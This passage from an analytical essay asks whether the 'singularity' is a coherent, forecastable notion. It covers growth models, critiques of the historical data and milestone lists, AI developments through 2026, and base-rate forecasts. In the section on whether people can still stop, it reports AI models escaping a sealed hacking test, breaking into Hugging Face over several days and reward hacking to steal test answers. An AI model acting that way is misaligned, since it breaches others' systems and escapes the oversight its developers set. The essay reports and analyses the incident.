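David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the question about economic output. Like Kremer, he lets growth depend on the size of the economy, but he estimates the strength of that dependence from the data. In his equation, the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is gross world product, the world's total output. For any B above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he notes that Kremer and von Foerster found a B of 1 for population. His own estimate for output since 10,000 BC is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

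Roodman also added chance to his model. Random shocks constantly hit the economy and their effects carry forward, so a plague that halves output also lowers growth afterwards. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures from any starting point, whereas von Foerster drew one curve and treated every departure from it as an error that had no effect on later years.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found that this spread made an explosion to infinity practically certain when starting from the 2019 economy, with a median date of 2047. A new version of the paper (Roodman, 2026) gives the same median year.

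Roodman does not take the model's infinity literally. When he let the economy use up or build up natural resources in the model, explosive growth could turn into collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term, which is a more modest claim than a predicted date and easier to defend, and that the steady growth of rich countries in the last century is a poor guide to this long-term behaviour.

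The model fits the past well, perhaps too well. Roodman found that most historical figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions the model predicted for them. If those distributions were the right width, only about a fifth of the figures would fall in that range. The record is therefore smoother than the model predicts. One likely explanation is that the historians who estimated ancient output had few facts and drew smooth lines between them.

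The steady growth of recent decades is also a problem for his view, which implies that a bigger economy should have grown faster. He replies in an article for Open Philanthropy that history contains other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation. He grants that this one may be different and that nobody can be sure.

### What the ancient data can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the ancient figures are too poor for curve fitting to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

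Hanson's growth rate for two million years of foraging rests on a line through a couple of data points. He discarded three old guesses about population and used two newer ones based partly on genetics, though the geneticists had said only that they could not rule out exponential growth. His estimate that farming sped up growth 250-fold depends on this foraging rate. If forager populations instead doubled every 1,700 years, as radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado suggest, farming only doubled the growth rate.

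The studies also share sources. DeLong built his output series from population estimates by assuming that income per person hardly changed for most of history, and Hanson used DeLong's series. DeLong warns that agreement among population estimates "does not mean that the estimates are correct—just that they are the same".

A curve that fits one set of ancient population estimates can be far off another, because the estimates sometimes differ widely. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while Kremer's figure is 170 million. For 10,000 BC the formula gives 16 million, four times Kremer's figure.

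AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fitted a curve to each period of the record separately, to see when each curve would reach infinity. The results appear below with the dates from longer fits, including one from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000) and a recent refit from Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*.

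| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Output, AD 1–500 | between 1700 and 2000 |
| AI Impacts | Output, 500–1000 | about 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Output, 1300–1950 | late twentieth century |
| Hanson's best hyperbola | Output, last two million years | 2004 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1–1958 | 2026, give or take 5.5 years |
| Yakovenko | Population, from about 1700 | 2030 |
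| Roodman | Output since 10,000 BC | median 2047 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | 2052, give or take 10 years |

Several of these dates have passed. The recent estimates cluster in the next few decades, but their agreement is less impressive than it may seem, because they share much of their data and all include the huge acceleration after 1700. Any hyperbola fitted to that acceleration will reach infinity fairly soon afterwards.

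Yakovenko's refit of population since 10,000 BC differs from both Hanson's jumps and von Foerster's curve. He found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 2,100 years, then gradually accelerated and became hyperbolic around 1700. The long period of steady growth matches Hanson's view, but the growth was less than half as fast as in his farming mode, and continuous acceleration followed instead of a new steady rate.

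Roodman replies that Garfinkel mainly rejects a B of exactly 1, while the important question is whether B is above 0. Roodman is right that a B of 0.55 would be enough for a singularity, but a positive B does not rule out a jump in growth. If growth had been flat at 0.03% for ten thousand years and then moved once to 2%, a single equation fitted to the whole record would still give a positive B, because the economy was larger after the jump than before it. Showing a continuous curve would require evidence that growth was already speeding up within the farming era, where the data are weakest.

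Nobody seriously disputes that growth has been far faster in the last two or three centuries than ever before. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* makes this point and adds that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain it. Either explanation would be some reason to take another acceleration seriously. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective", on which someone who trusts none of the models should still give another speed-up some probability because growth has sped up before.

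### Lists of milestones

Some writers avoid the problem of ancient statistics by listing the major turning points since the origin of life, or of humans, and measuring the gaps between them. The gaps shrink over time, and the lists seem to converge on a date.

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev analysed two such lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), one from Kurzweil's book and the other from the physicist Alexander Panov. He found that a simple hyperbola fits each almost perfectly, reaching infinity around 2029 for Kurzweil's list and around 2027 for Panov's. He was struck by how close these dates are to von Foerster's.

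He reads the date as a turning point after which change will slow down, whereas Kurzweil expects an explosion. This is the "inflexion point" in Sandberg's list of meanings. He has good evidence of this for population, whose growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). It covers about 40,000 years, and each gap between events is half as long as the one before, so history seems to converge around 2040. He asked whether the pattern might be only a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events.

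His doubt is well founded. If important events had happened at a constant rate, but a historian's chance of listing one were inversely proportional to its age, an event from 10,000 years ago would be a tenth as likely to appear as one from 1,000 years ago. The list would then contain as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000. The gaps between listed events would shrink steadily towards the historian's own time, even though events had not become more frequent.

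Shrinking gaps also keep the projected date close to the end of the list. If each gap is half the one before, the remaining gaps add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... of the last one, which equals one more gap of the same length. A list whose last two entries are 1960 and 2000 therefore converges on 2040. A similar list made in 1900, ending with railways and electricity, would have given a date in the twentieth century.

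Korotayev's strongest reply is that two people independently made lists that gave almost the same date. But they wrote within a few years of each other and drew on the same general picture of history, so a shared bias would produce the same agreement. The match with von Foerster's formula is harder to explain this way, because a population estimate doesn't depend on choosing which events matter. Yet that formula had already failed by the time Korotayev compared the dates. Milestone lists are therefore much weaker evidence than even the poor population and output figures.

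### Verdict

| Criterion | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Met: growth slowed for centuries at a time, and world population even fell around the time of the Black Death, but it recovered and went on growing | Met today: the 4 million people of 10,000 BC are one for every 2,000 alive now |
| Sudden acceleration | Met for industry, which brought a clear change of rate within a few centuries; not shown for farming, where Hanson's 250-fold jump depends on a handful of guesses | Not shown for the world as a whole; Hanson's next mode would meet it, if it comes |
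| Unpredictability | Met: economists around 1800 missed the acceleration, and the formula that matched it best missed its end | Not met: people from earlier periods could have understood growth in numbers and wealth if someone had explained it |

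## Artificial intelligence as the present candidate

Several people who build or invest in AI say that the next break has already begun. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. In the same letter, which Kahn (2026) quotes in *Welcome to the singularity*, they called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

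AI is the first candidate that people can examine while it is happening. Nobody knows how it will end, so any verdict on it is provisional. But people have recorded forecasts and measurements of AI, while the first farmers left no such records of farming.

### Who says it has begun

In June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main evidence was that people already use AI to do AI research faster. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help. He described two other feedback loops: AI earns money that pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots.

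Altman's essay describes growth in two incompatible ways. In the first, progress follows "one smooth curve", an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kevin Kelly gives a similar reason for saying that an exponential contains no singularity. In the second, AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. That would bend the curve, but Altman described it only as a possibility.

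He went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Yet he also said there had been no single tipping point and that the curve "can go one way or another", according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as 'terrifying'*. If the curve can still go either way, the change is not irreversible in the way that crossing an event horizon is.

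Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has repeatedly announced the singularity. In February 2025 he said that humanity was "on the event horizon", and in January 2026 and again in July he said that it had entered the singularity. In November he wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* points out that he did not name a model or give specific evidence.

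Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October that "the singularity is here". Clark (2026) wrote more cautiously of the singularity's "early stages" when he introduced the text of the lecture in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in May of the "foothills of the singularity".

These people don't all mean the same thing. Musk means superintelligence, Clark means science moving faster than humans can follow, and the Collisons were looking at new businesses. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The executives also have a commercial interest in the claim, although some of them warn of the dangers.

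### Frozen weights and missing ladders

Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, responded to Altman the same month in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argue that a singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence. They think today's systems do neither.

Riemer and Peter's first argument rests on the fact that a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, stay fixed once training ends. Earlier in July, OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter point out that the models were identical afterwards and had learned nothing from the break-in. A smarter model requires another training run on tens of thousands of chips, and people select the data and decide when to start.

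Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that machines design better machines, so a model with fixed weights could still contribute to one by designing its successor. People still start and direct each round of improvement, which is a more important objection than the fixed weights.

Their second argument is that human and machine abilities do not fall on a single scale. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting contracts but fails at things any child can do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar point in reply to Musk, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself in all conditions. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

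LeCun's point is a good objection to Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived. It matters less for irreversibility, acceleration and unpredictability, because a technology can transform the world without being good at everything. Steam engines did so, although they too could not do most of what a child can do.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman replied to both Musk and Altman in October. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he grants that AI systems can already improve parts of their own learning machinery. The program Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly edits its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at finding later changes. Another program, AlphaEvolve, has worked on algorithms used to train its own language model.

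Klainerman compares this to attempts to make a living cell. Chemists have produced many of the components but cannot make them sustain one another. A reaction that works alone may fail when other compounds are present. He argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is similarly far from a self-sustaining process.

He is right that working parts don't guarantee a working whole. But a singularity can still involve people. The Industrial Revolution sped up growth through a feedback loop between science and craft, and people took part in every step. The lack of autonomous self-improvement is therefore good evidence that no intelligence explosion has happened yet, but much weaker evidence about whether AI meets the three criteria.

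### How fast AI is improving

The nonprofit METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of the longest task, in the time a human expert would need, that the agent completes at least half the time. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, the horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months.

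The method gets harder to use as the horizon grows. To test an agent that can do a week's work, researchers need many tasks that take a week or more, and experts who will spend that long on each one. Two points also cannot show whether the doubling time has become shorter, because they fit steady exponential growth as well as hyperbolic growth.

The gaps between new models have shrunk too. Shivam cites figures compiled by *Forbes* showing that the gap between Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73. Each gap was about 40% of the one before. If that had continued, the next two gaps would have been about 29 and 12 days, and all the remaining gaps would have added up to about seven weeks, a finite-time singularity in product launches. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days across 2026. The pattern also depends on what people choose to count, as with lists of historical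 milestones, because companies decide which versions get a new number.

Better evidence of a feedback loop comes from AI's role in AI research. Shivam reports several of Anthropic's own figures:

- The company's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that it adds to its products.
- In a test of making training code run faster, one model achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, against about four times for a skilled human.
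- On one open-ended safety problem, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best available. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

Humans chose the safety problem and wrote the rules for scoring it. Anthropic says its models still have large weaknesses in choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

Those weaknesses matter because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose that writing code takes up half of the work in AI research. Even if AI did all of it instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work. AI could therefore write a large share of the code and still have a fairly small effect on the pace of research.

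Shivam reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts even Altman thinks the threshold has been crossed. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. He compares working with them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

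Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains why continual learning is difficult. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and training it on a new task changes those weights without regard to the old task, so its performance on the old task collapses. The network has room for both tasks, since it can learn them when trained on both together. Developers can therefore mix old examples in with the new ones, but the number of old examples keeps growing, and Erden thinks this becomes impractical for a machine that has to keep learning over a long time in the real world.

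This probably slows AI research without stopping it. A company that trains a new model every few months can include what it has learned since the last one. Each round of training is slow and expensive, but later models can still build on earlier ones.

### A burst of mathematics

The strongest evidence for Clark's version of the claim, that AI speeds up science, comes from mathematics. According to Kahn, in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had written on more than 370 open problems. Klainerman notes that by then there were also claimed AI results on four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Some of these claims may be wrong, and Klainerman accepts only that "many" are correct.

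EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems.

Clark expects the effect to spread through a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these make still better AI possible. However, mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs trials in people, which take time however clever its designer is. Klainerman himself says that AI has affected mathematics more than any other science.

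Counting proofs has the same weakness as counting books after Gutenberg. Even within mathematics, people may need months or years to work through the October papers, so human understanding has not sped up nearly as much as the output of proofs.

### Is the economy speeding up?

The earlier cases used population and economic output to test for sudden acceleration, and AI should face the same test. Stripe gave Kahn these figures for 2026:

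- New sign-ups rose 50% on the year before, the company's largest jump ever.
- The number of companies formed through Atlas, its service for setting up American corporations, more than doubled.
- The typical new customer earned 50% more revenue than the typical new customer of 2025 had earned at the same stage.

These are large changes, but Stripe's data cover only its own customers. It may have won business from competitors, or attracted the kind of founder who uses AI most. Official data partly support Stripe's findings. According to a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census data, the number of one-person firms has risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat.

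The institute thinks AI agents now let one person do work that once required employees. That is plausible, but a new firm does not necessarily add to the economy's output. Someone who leaves a job to do the same work alone creates a firm but produces no more than before.

Clark described an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* gives the present figure as $30.77 trillion. Output would therefore rise 43% in four years, or about 9% a year, which is fast enough to double the economy in less than eight years. Part of the rise could be inflation if the figures are in current dollars.

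If real growth did reach 9% within four years, it would meet both readings of sudden acceleration, because four years is less than a lifetime and much less than the 20 years or more that modern economies have typically taken to double. Growth would still be far slower than in Robin Hanson's next growth mode, in which the economy doubles within months or weeks. But the 9% figure is an AI company's extreme scenario, not a measurement. EconoTimes calls the wider economic payoff uncertain and, according to an IMF staff note it cites, infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains.

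Output has not clearly jumped so far, but this is only weak evidence that it won't later. An economist who looked for the Industrial Revolution in British output figures for 1780 would have missed it. But computers and the internet raised productivity growth only temporarily, and an observer in 2026 cannot yet tell which precedent AI will follow.

### Can people still stop?

Altman's "event horizon" implies that humanity has passed a point of no return. Bostrom takes the comparison seriously. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the horizon without noticing. If the singularity is like that, people can't confirm or refute Altman's claim by how life feels today, but they can ask what would happen if they tried to stop.

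Further AI development would be easier to stop than farming was, because a leading model needs a large data centre, while early farmers could clear a field anywhere. If people stopped training new models, the existing ones would not go on improving by themselves because, as Riemer and Peter point out, their weights are frozen.

The main obstacle to stopping AI development is competition. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, in case automated research begins to move faster than institutions can follow. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Vinge described the same pressure. A company may halt a training run for a few weeks without falling behind its competitors, but it would fall behind if it stopped altogether.

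Political pressure to stop has grown since then. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. He thought a good outcome was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang and Ansari evidently think people can still stop, since their appeals would otherwise make no sense.

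The break-in at Hugging Face is the best argument that people have already lost control of AI. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, said it showed that AI had "slipped from our control". According to Shivam's summary of Hugging Face's investigation, the models took about 17,600 actions over several days and changed tactics whenever something blocked them.

Losing control for several days is different from losing it permanently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, described the behaviour as reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The models were trying to steal the answers to their test. That is alarming in models that can break into other companies, but they had not adopted a goal of their own that would make them resist a shutdown.

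### What a halt could not undo

Stopping further progress would leave existing AI in place. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable computers can then keep a copy. A government could not collect all these copies, even if it closed data centres. The knowledge of how to build AI would also remain after a ban, as it would with nuclear weapons.

That makes AI hard to abolish, but it does not show that people depend on AI to survive. If everyone switched off the AI models of the last few years on the same day, many companies would struggle, and some of Stripe's new one-person firms would fail because their owners could not do the work alone. Software companies would have to maintain a lot of code that no person had written. But hospitals, farms and power stations ran without these models a few years ago, and most of the people who ran them are still working.

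Dependence on AI could grow quickly. Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day for increasingly important tasks. Such dependence can develop without anyone intending it, as in the town that replaced its wells with water pipes. If companies stop training junior programmers because AI writes the code, programming skill will become rare within a generation.

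Mathematics may offer an early example. Klainerman reports that many young mathematicians now wonder whether a career in the field still makes sense. A science could lose its experts, much as some ancient scripts may have lost their readers, and the result would be lost knowledge rather than dependence.

### Forecasts that came true

AI has been forecast far more than any of the other cases, and some of the forecasts have held up well. Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In July 2026 a mathematician used an Anthropic model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades, and the October papers followed. Altman also wrote that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, which nobody can check yet.

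The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to propose good conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman called this prediction irresponsible in October, arguing that proving theorems is only part of mathematics and that inventing new concepts is the greater achievement. AI systems learn by reducing some measure of error, and he asked what error a machine would have been reducing if it had discovered calculus.

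Events since then have favored Tsimerman's view, though they have not settled the dispute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mathematicians have not yet understood the proof, so it is unclear whether it contains a new concept of the kind Klainerman has in mind.

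Other people have underestimated AI. One reader who argued with LeCun in November remembered mocking ChatGPT in 2024 because it could not count the letters in "strawberry". That is only an anecdote, but AI's uneven progress makes such mistakes easy. A system that fails at a child's task today may solve a famous problem two years later and still fail at other tasks a child can do.

AI is hard to call unpredictable in the looser sense, since Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all wrote about self-improving machines long ago. Today's forecasts also cover nearly every possibility, so someone will be able to say they predicted whatever happens. Altman expects the result to be "awesome for the world", while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to Common Dreams, sees a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

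The looser reading is weak because, with enough forecasters, somebody will be right by luck, and people living through the change will still not know whom to believe. A fairer test is whether people had good reason to expect the outcome beforehand. AI may well meet this version of the unpredictability criterion, since well-informed people disagree about whether the future will be wonderful or fatal.

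### A proof nobody yet understands

Alpöge's proof is the closest thing so far to a test of the stricter reading of unpredictability. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified it as correct.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof independently and found no errors. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran the parts that the theorems depend on through a second, separately written checker, so that a bug in one checker would be unlikely to affect both.

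Mathematicians can therefore be almost certain that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, another Fields Medallist, pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. That includes Alpöge, who directed Claude towards a promising approach but says it often "outpaced" him and made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

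There are good reasons to think that people will catch up, although their present position resembles that of Vinge's goldfish. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and might become much simpler. He also said that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke. By 25 November Rubinstein was checking a shortened version. Part of the difficulty is that the code is untidy, and untidy code can be impossible to follow whether a person or an AI wrote it.

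The argument also seems to use familiar mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which human mathematicians created and can teach.

Rubinstein has started writing an explanation with help from three AI systems. His draft runs to 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres also cites, expects extracting the ideas to take years. A proof that people can understand after years of work would not meet the stricter reading.

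The pace of AI's results could become a more serious problem than their difficulty. If AI produces results faster than people can understand them, the number that nobody understands will keep growing, even though each one is understandable by itself. Suppose a team needs a year to understand a proof and AI produces a hundred such proofs a year. With ten teams, the number of proofs nobody understands would grow by 90 a year. AI could help write the explanations, as it did for Rubinstein, but people would still have to read them.

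### Verdict

| Criterion | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Probably met: competition makes AI hard to give up and nobody can recall published models, but widespread use is only a few years old | Not met today: switching AI off would do great economic harm, but people could still live without it; dependence may change this |
| Sudden acceleration | Not shown for economic output, although AI itself is improving very fast and has produced a burst of mathematical results | Not shown; growth of 9% a year by 2030, as in Clark's extreme scenario, would meet it |
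| Unpredictability | Doubtful: many people foresaw self-improving AI, but they disagree completely about where it will lead | Not met so far: nobody yet understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians can probably learn to; superintelligence might meet it |

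## Whether the notion is precise enough for forecasts

Whether AI will meet the three criteria depends on events in the coming decades, so people have to forecast it. A useful forecast needs an event that observers can later agree has or has not happened, because otherwise nobody could show that the forecast was wrong. It also needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such events occur. A forecast of rain in Leeds tomorrow has both, because a rain gauge will show whether it rained and decades of weather records give a starting estimate.

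Of the three criteria, sudden acceleration comes closest to an event forecasters can check. They can ask whether world output will grow faster than a stated rate before a stated date. Even then the answer may take a long time, since economic historians were still revising their estimates of eighteenth-century British growth two hundred years later. Irreversibility is harder to check, because its stricter reading depends on what would happen if people went back, which nobody will know unless they try. To check unpredictability, someone would have to search every earlier forecast and decide which ones were close enough.

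### Too many meanings

Sandberg reports that some critics want people to stop using the word "singularity" because they conflate its nine meanings. He adds that a singularity may be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or global, and that it may unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Combining the nine meanings with two scopes and four timescales gives 72 possibilities. Many make little sense, but two people who both forecast a singularity by 2045 can easily have different ones in mind.

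Eden defends the notion but concedes that the word covers two very different scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which people do, by merging with their technology. Writers usually present the machine version as a threat and the human version as a triumph, so a forecast is little use to anyone trying to prepare unless the forecaster specifies which version is meant.

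Forecasters can remove this ambiguity by stating a definition first. But the definition then fully specifies what they are predicting, and the word "singularity" adds very little.

### Extrapolated curves

Many forecasts of a singularity extend a curve of past progress. The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, calls this wishful thinking. One of his examples is the direct link between brain and computer, which let people send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the link would be as fast as speech by 2020.

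Two measurements cannot support that date. If speech carries 150 words a minute, at five letters a word and 8 bits a letter, it transmits 6,000 bits a minute. If the measured speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would match speech by about 2013. If it instead rose by the same amount each year, it would not match speech until the twenty-seventh century. Nordmann's own objection is that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which neither projection takes into account.

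He also doubts that technology is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer arrive, and he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered less. One reader tried to confirm this by listing changes since about 1957, but changed his mind as the list grew. Neither man's list settles the question, because lists of inventions, like lists of historical milestones, depend on who compiles them.

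*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a failed extrapolation by the historian Henry Adams. In 1909 he used the doubling of coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics who prefer S-curves, which flatten out, have made similar mistakes. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

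### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the assumption that machine intelligence could grow fast enough for a singularity. Harris summarizes his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which gives these reasons among others:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent far more on research. By one estimate, research productivity fell eighteen-fold.
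- **One slow part can hold back the rest.** AI needs progress in search, computation, storage and many other components.
- **Resources run short.** Packing more transistors into the same space takes more money and energy and runs into physical limits.
- **Better hardware brings smaller gains in ability.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware has produced only linear gains.

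Thorstad concludes that a singularity is unlikely unless someone offers strong evidence for it, and he finds the existing arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, assumes that any rise in intelligence brings at least a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers points to Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer while people of average ability designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this example shows at most that the assumption holds at one level of intelligence, while an intelligence explosion requires it to hold at every level.

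Diminishing returns do not rule out explosive growth, however. Sandberg describes a model in which the growth of technology depends on existing technology, with an exponent θ, and on the capital used for research, with an exponent β. Each input has diminishing returns if its exponent is below 1. But better technology also produces more capital, so the two effects add up, and technology in the model reaches infinity at a finite date whenever θ + β is greater than 1, as with values of 0.5 and 0.6.

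One commenter on Harris's summary applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that if AI can do most useful work and people can turn extra output into more AI workers, standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Much therefore depends on how completely AI can replace human researchers, which nobody yet knows. Thorstad's reasons justify demanding evidence, but they don't show that growth must slow.

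The commenters were also arguing about different events. One insisted that the paper concerned a technological singularity, not an economic one. Another worried about AI that could overpower all humans. A third proposed calling it a singularity if the economy grew more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26% a year. Observers could settle the argument with a published statistic only under the third definition.

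### Disagreements about how history works

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are mostly disputes about history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view the two camps disagree on three questions that science cannot settle:

1. Can people build an intelligence that isn't biological, and would they recognise it?
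2. Over how long a period can anyone make sensible predictions about technology?
3. Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

They explain the third question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and is steady if the two keep pace. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is a singularity. One study they cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which favours the skeptics.

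The second question explains some otherwise puzzling disagreements. The economist Daron Acemoglu looks no more than ten years ahead and finds modest effects from AI, while Kurzweil starts with the Big Bang and finds a singularity. They could reach these conclusions even if they agreed on every fact about today's models.

Science can at least partly answer such questions, despite the claim that it cannot. Whether innovations are outpacing bottlenecks is partly a matter of measurement, and ten years of 15% growth would persuade most skeptics.

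Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in a coming transformation can help cause it. Companies and governments that expect enormous gains from AI race to develop it. Unlike a weather forecast, a widely believed forecast about AI may therefore make the predicted event happen sooner.

### Forecasting what nobody can foresee

If unpredictability is part of the definition of a singularity, nobody can foresee what follows one, and forecasts about life after it seem pointless.

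The usual reply is that when a singularity will happen and what will follow it are separate questions. An official can announce when staff will open a sealed ballot box without knowing who has won. Kendiukhov takes this position. His model gives a date for the singularity, after which he thinks change would be great enough to make "further forecasts impossible". In 1983 Vinge went further, claiming to be surer that the singularity would come than of how people would cause it.

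That reply defends forecasts of the date, but requiring unpredictability still has an odd consequence. Suppose someone today correctly describes the main features of life in 2060, after AI has changed nearly everything. On the looser reading of unpredictability, that transformation would not count as a singularity, however large it was, because somebody foresaw the outcome. So anyone who forecasts a singularity by 2060 is also forecasting that every description of 2060, including their own, will turn out wrong. Forecasters can avoid this by leaving unpredictability out of their definition of the event.

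### How often has it happened before?

The best argument for keeping the notion is that it gives forecasters a reference class. If fire, farming and industry were events of one kind, then such events recur, and forecasters should assign some probability to another one.

The forecast probability of a singularity depends on which past events people count. If k such events happened in T centuries, and they occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in the next century is 1 − e^(−k/T). For two events in 120 centuries, the chance is about 1.7%.

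| Events counted | Period | Number | Chance of another within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, farming and industry | 400,000 years, since fire use became widespread | 3 | 0.07% |
| Farming and industry | 200,000 years, a common age for *Homo sapiens* | 2 | 0.1% |
| Industry only | 12,000 years, since the last ice age | 1 | 0.8% |
| Farming and industry | 12,000 years, since the last ice age | 2 | 1.7% |
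| Five industrial and technological waves | 256 years, since 1770 | 5 | 86% |

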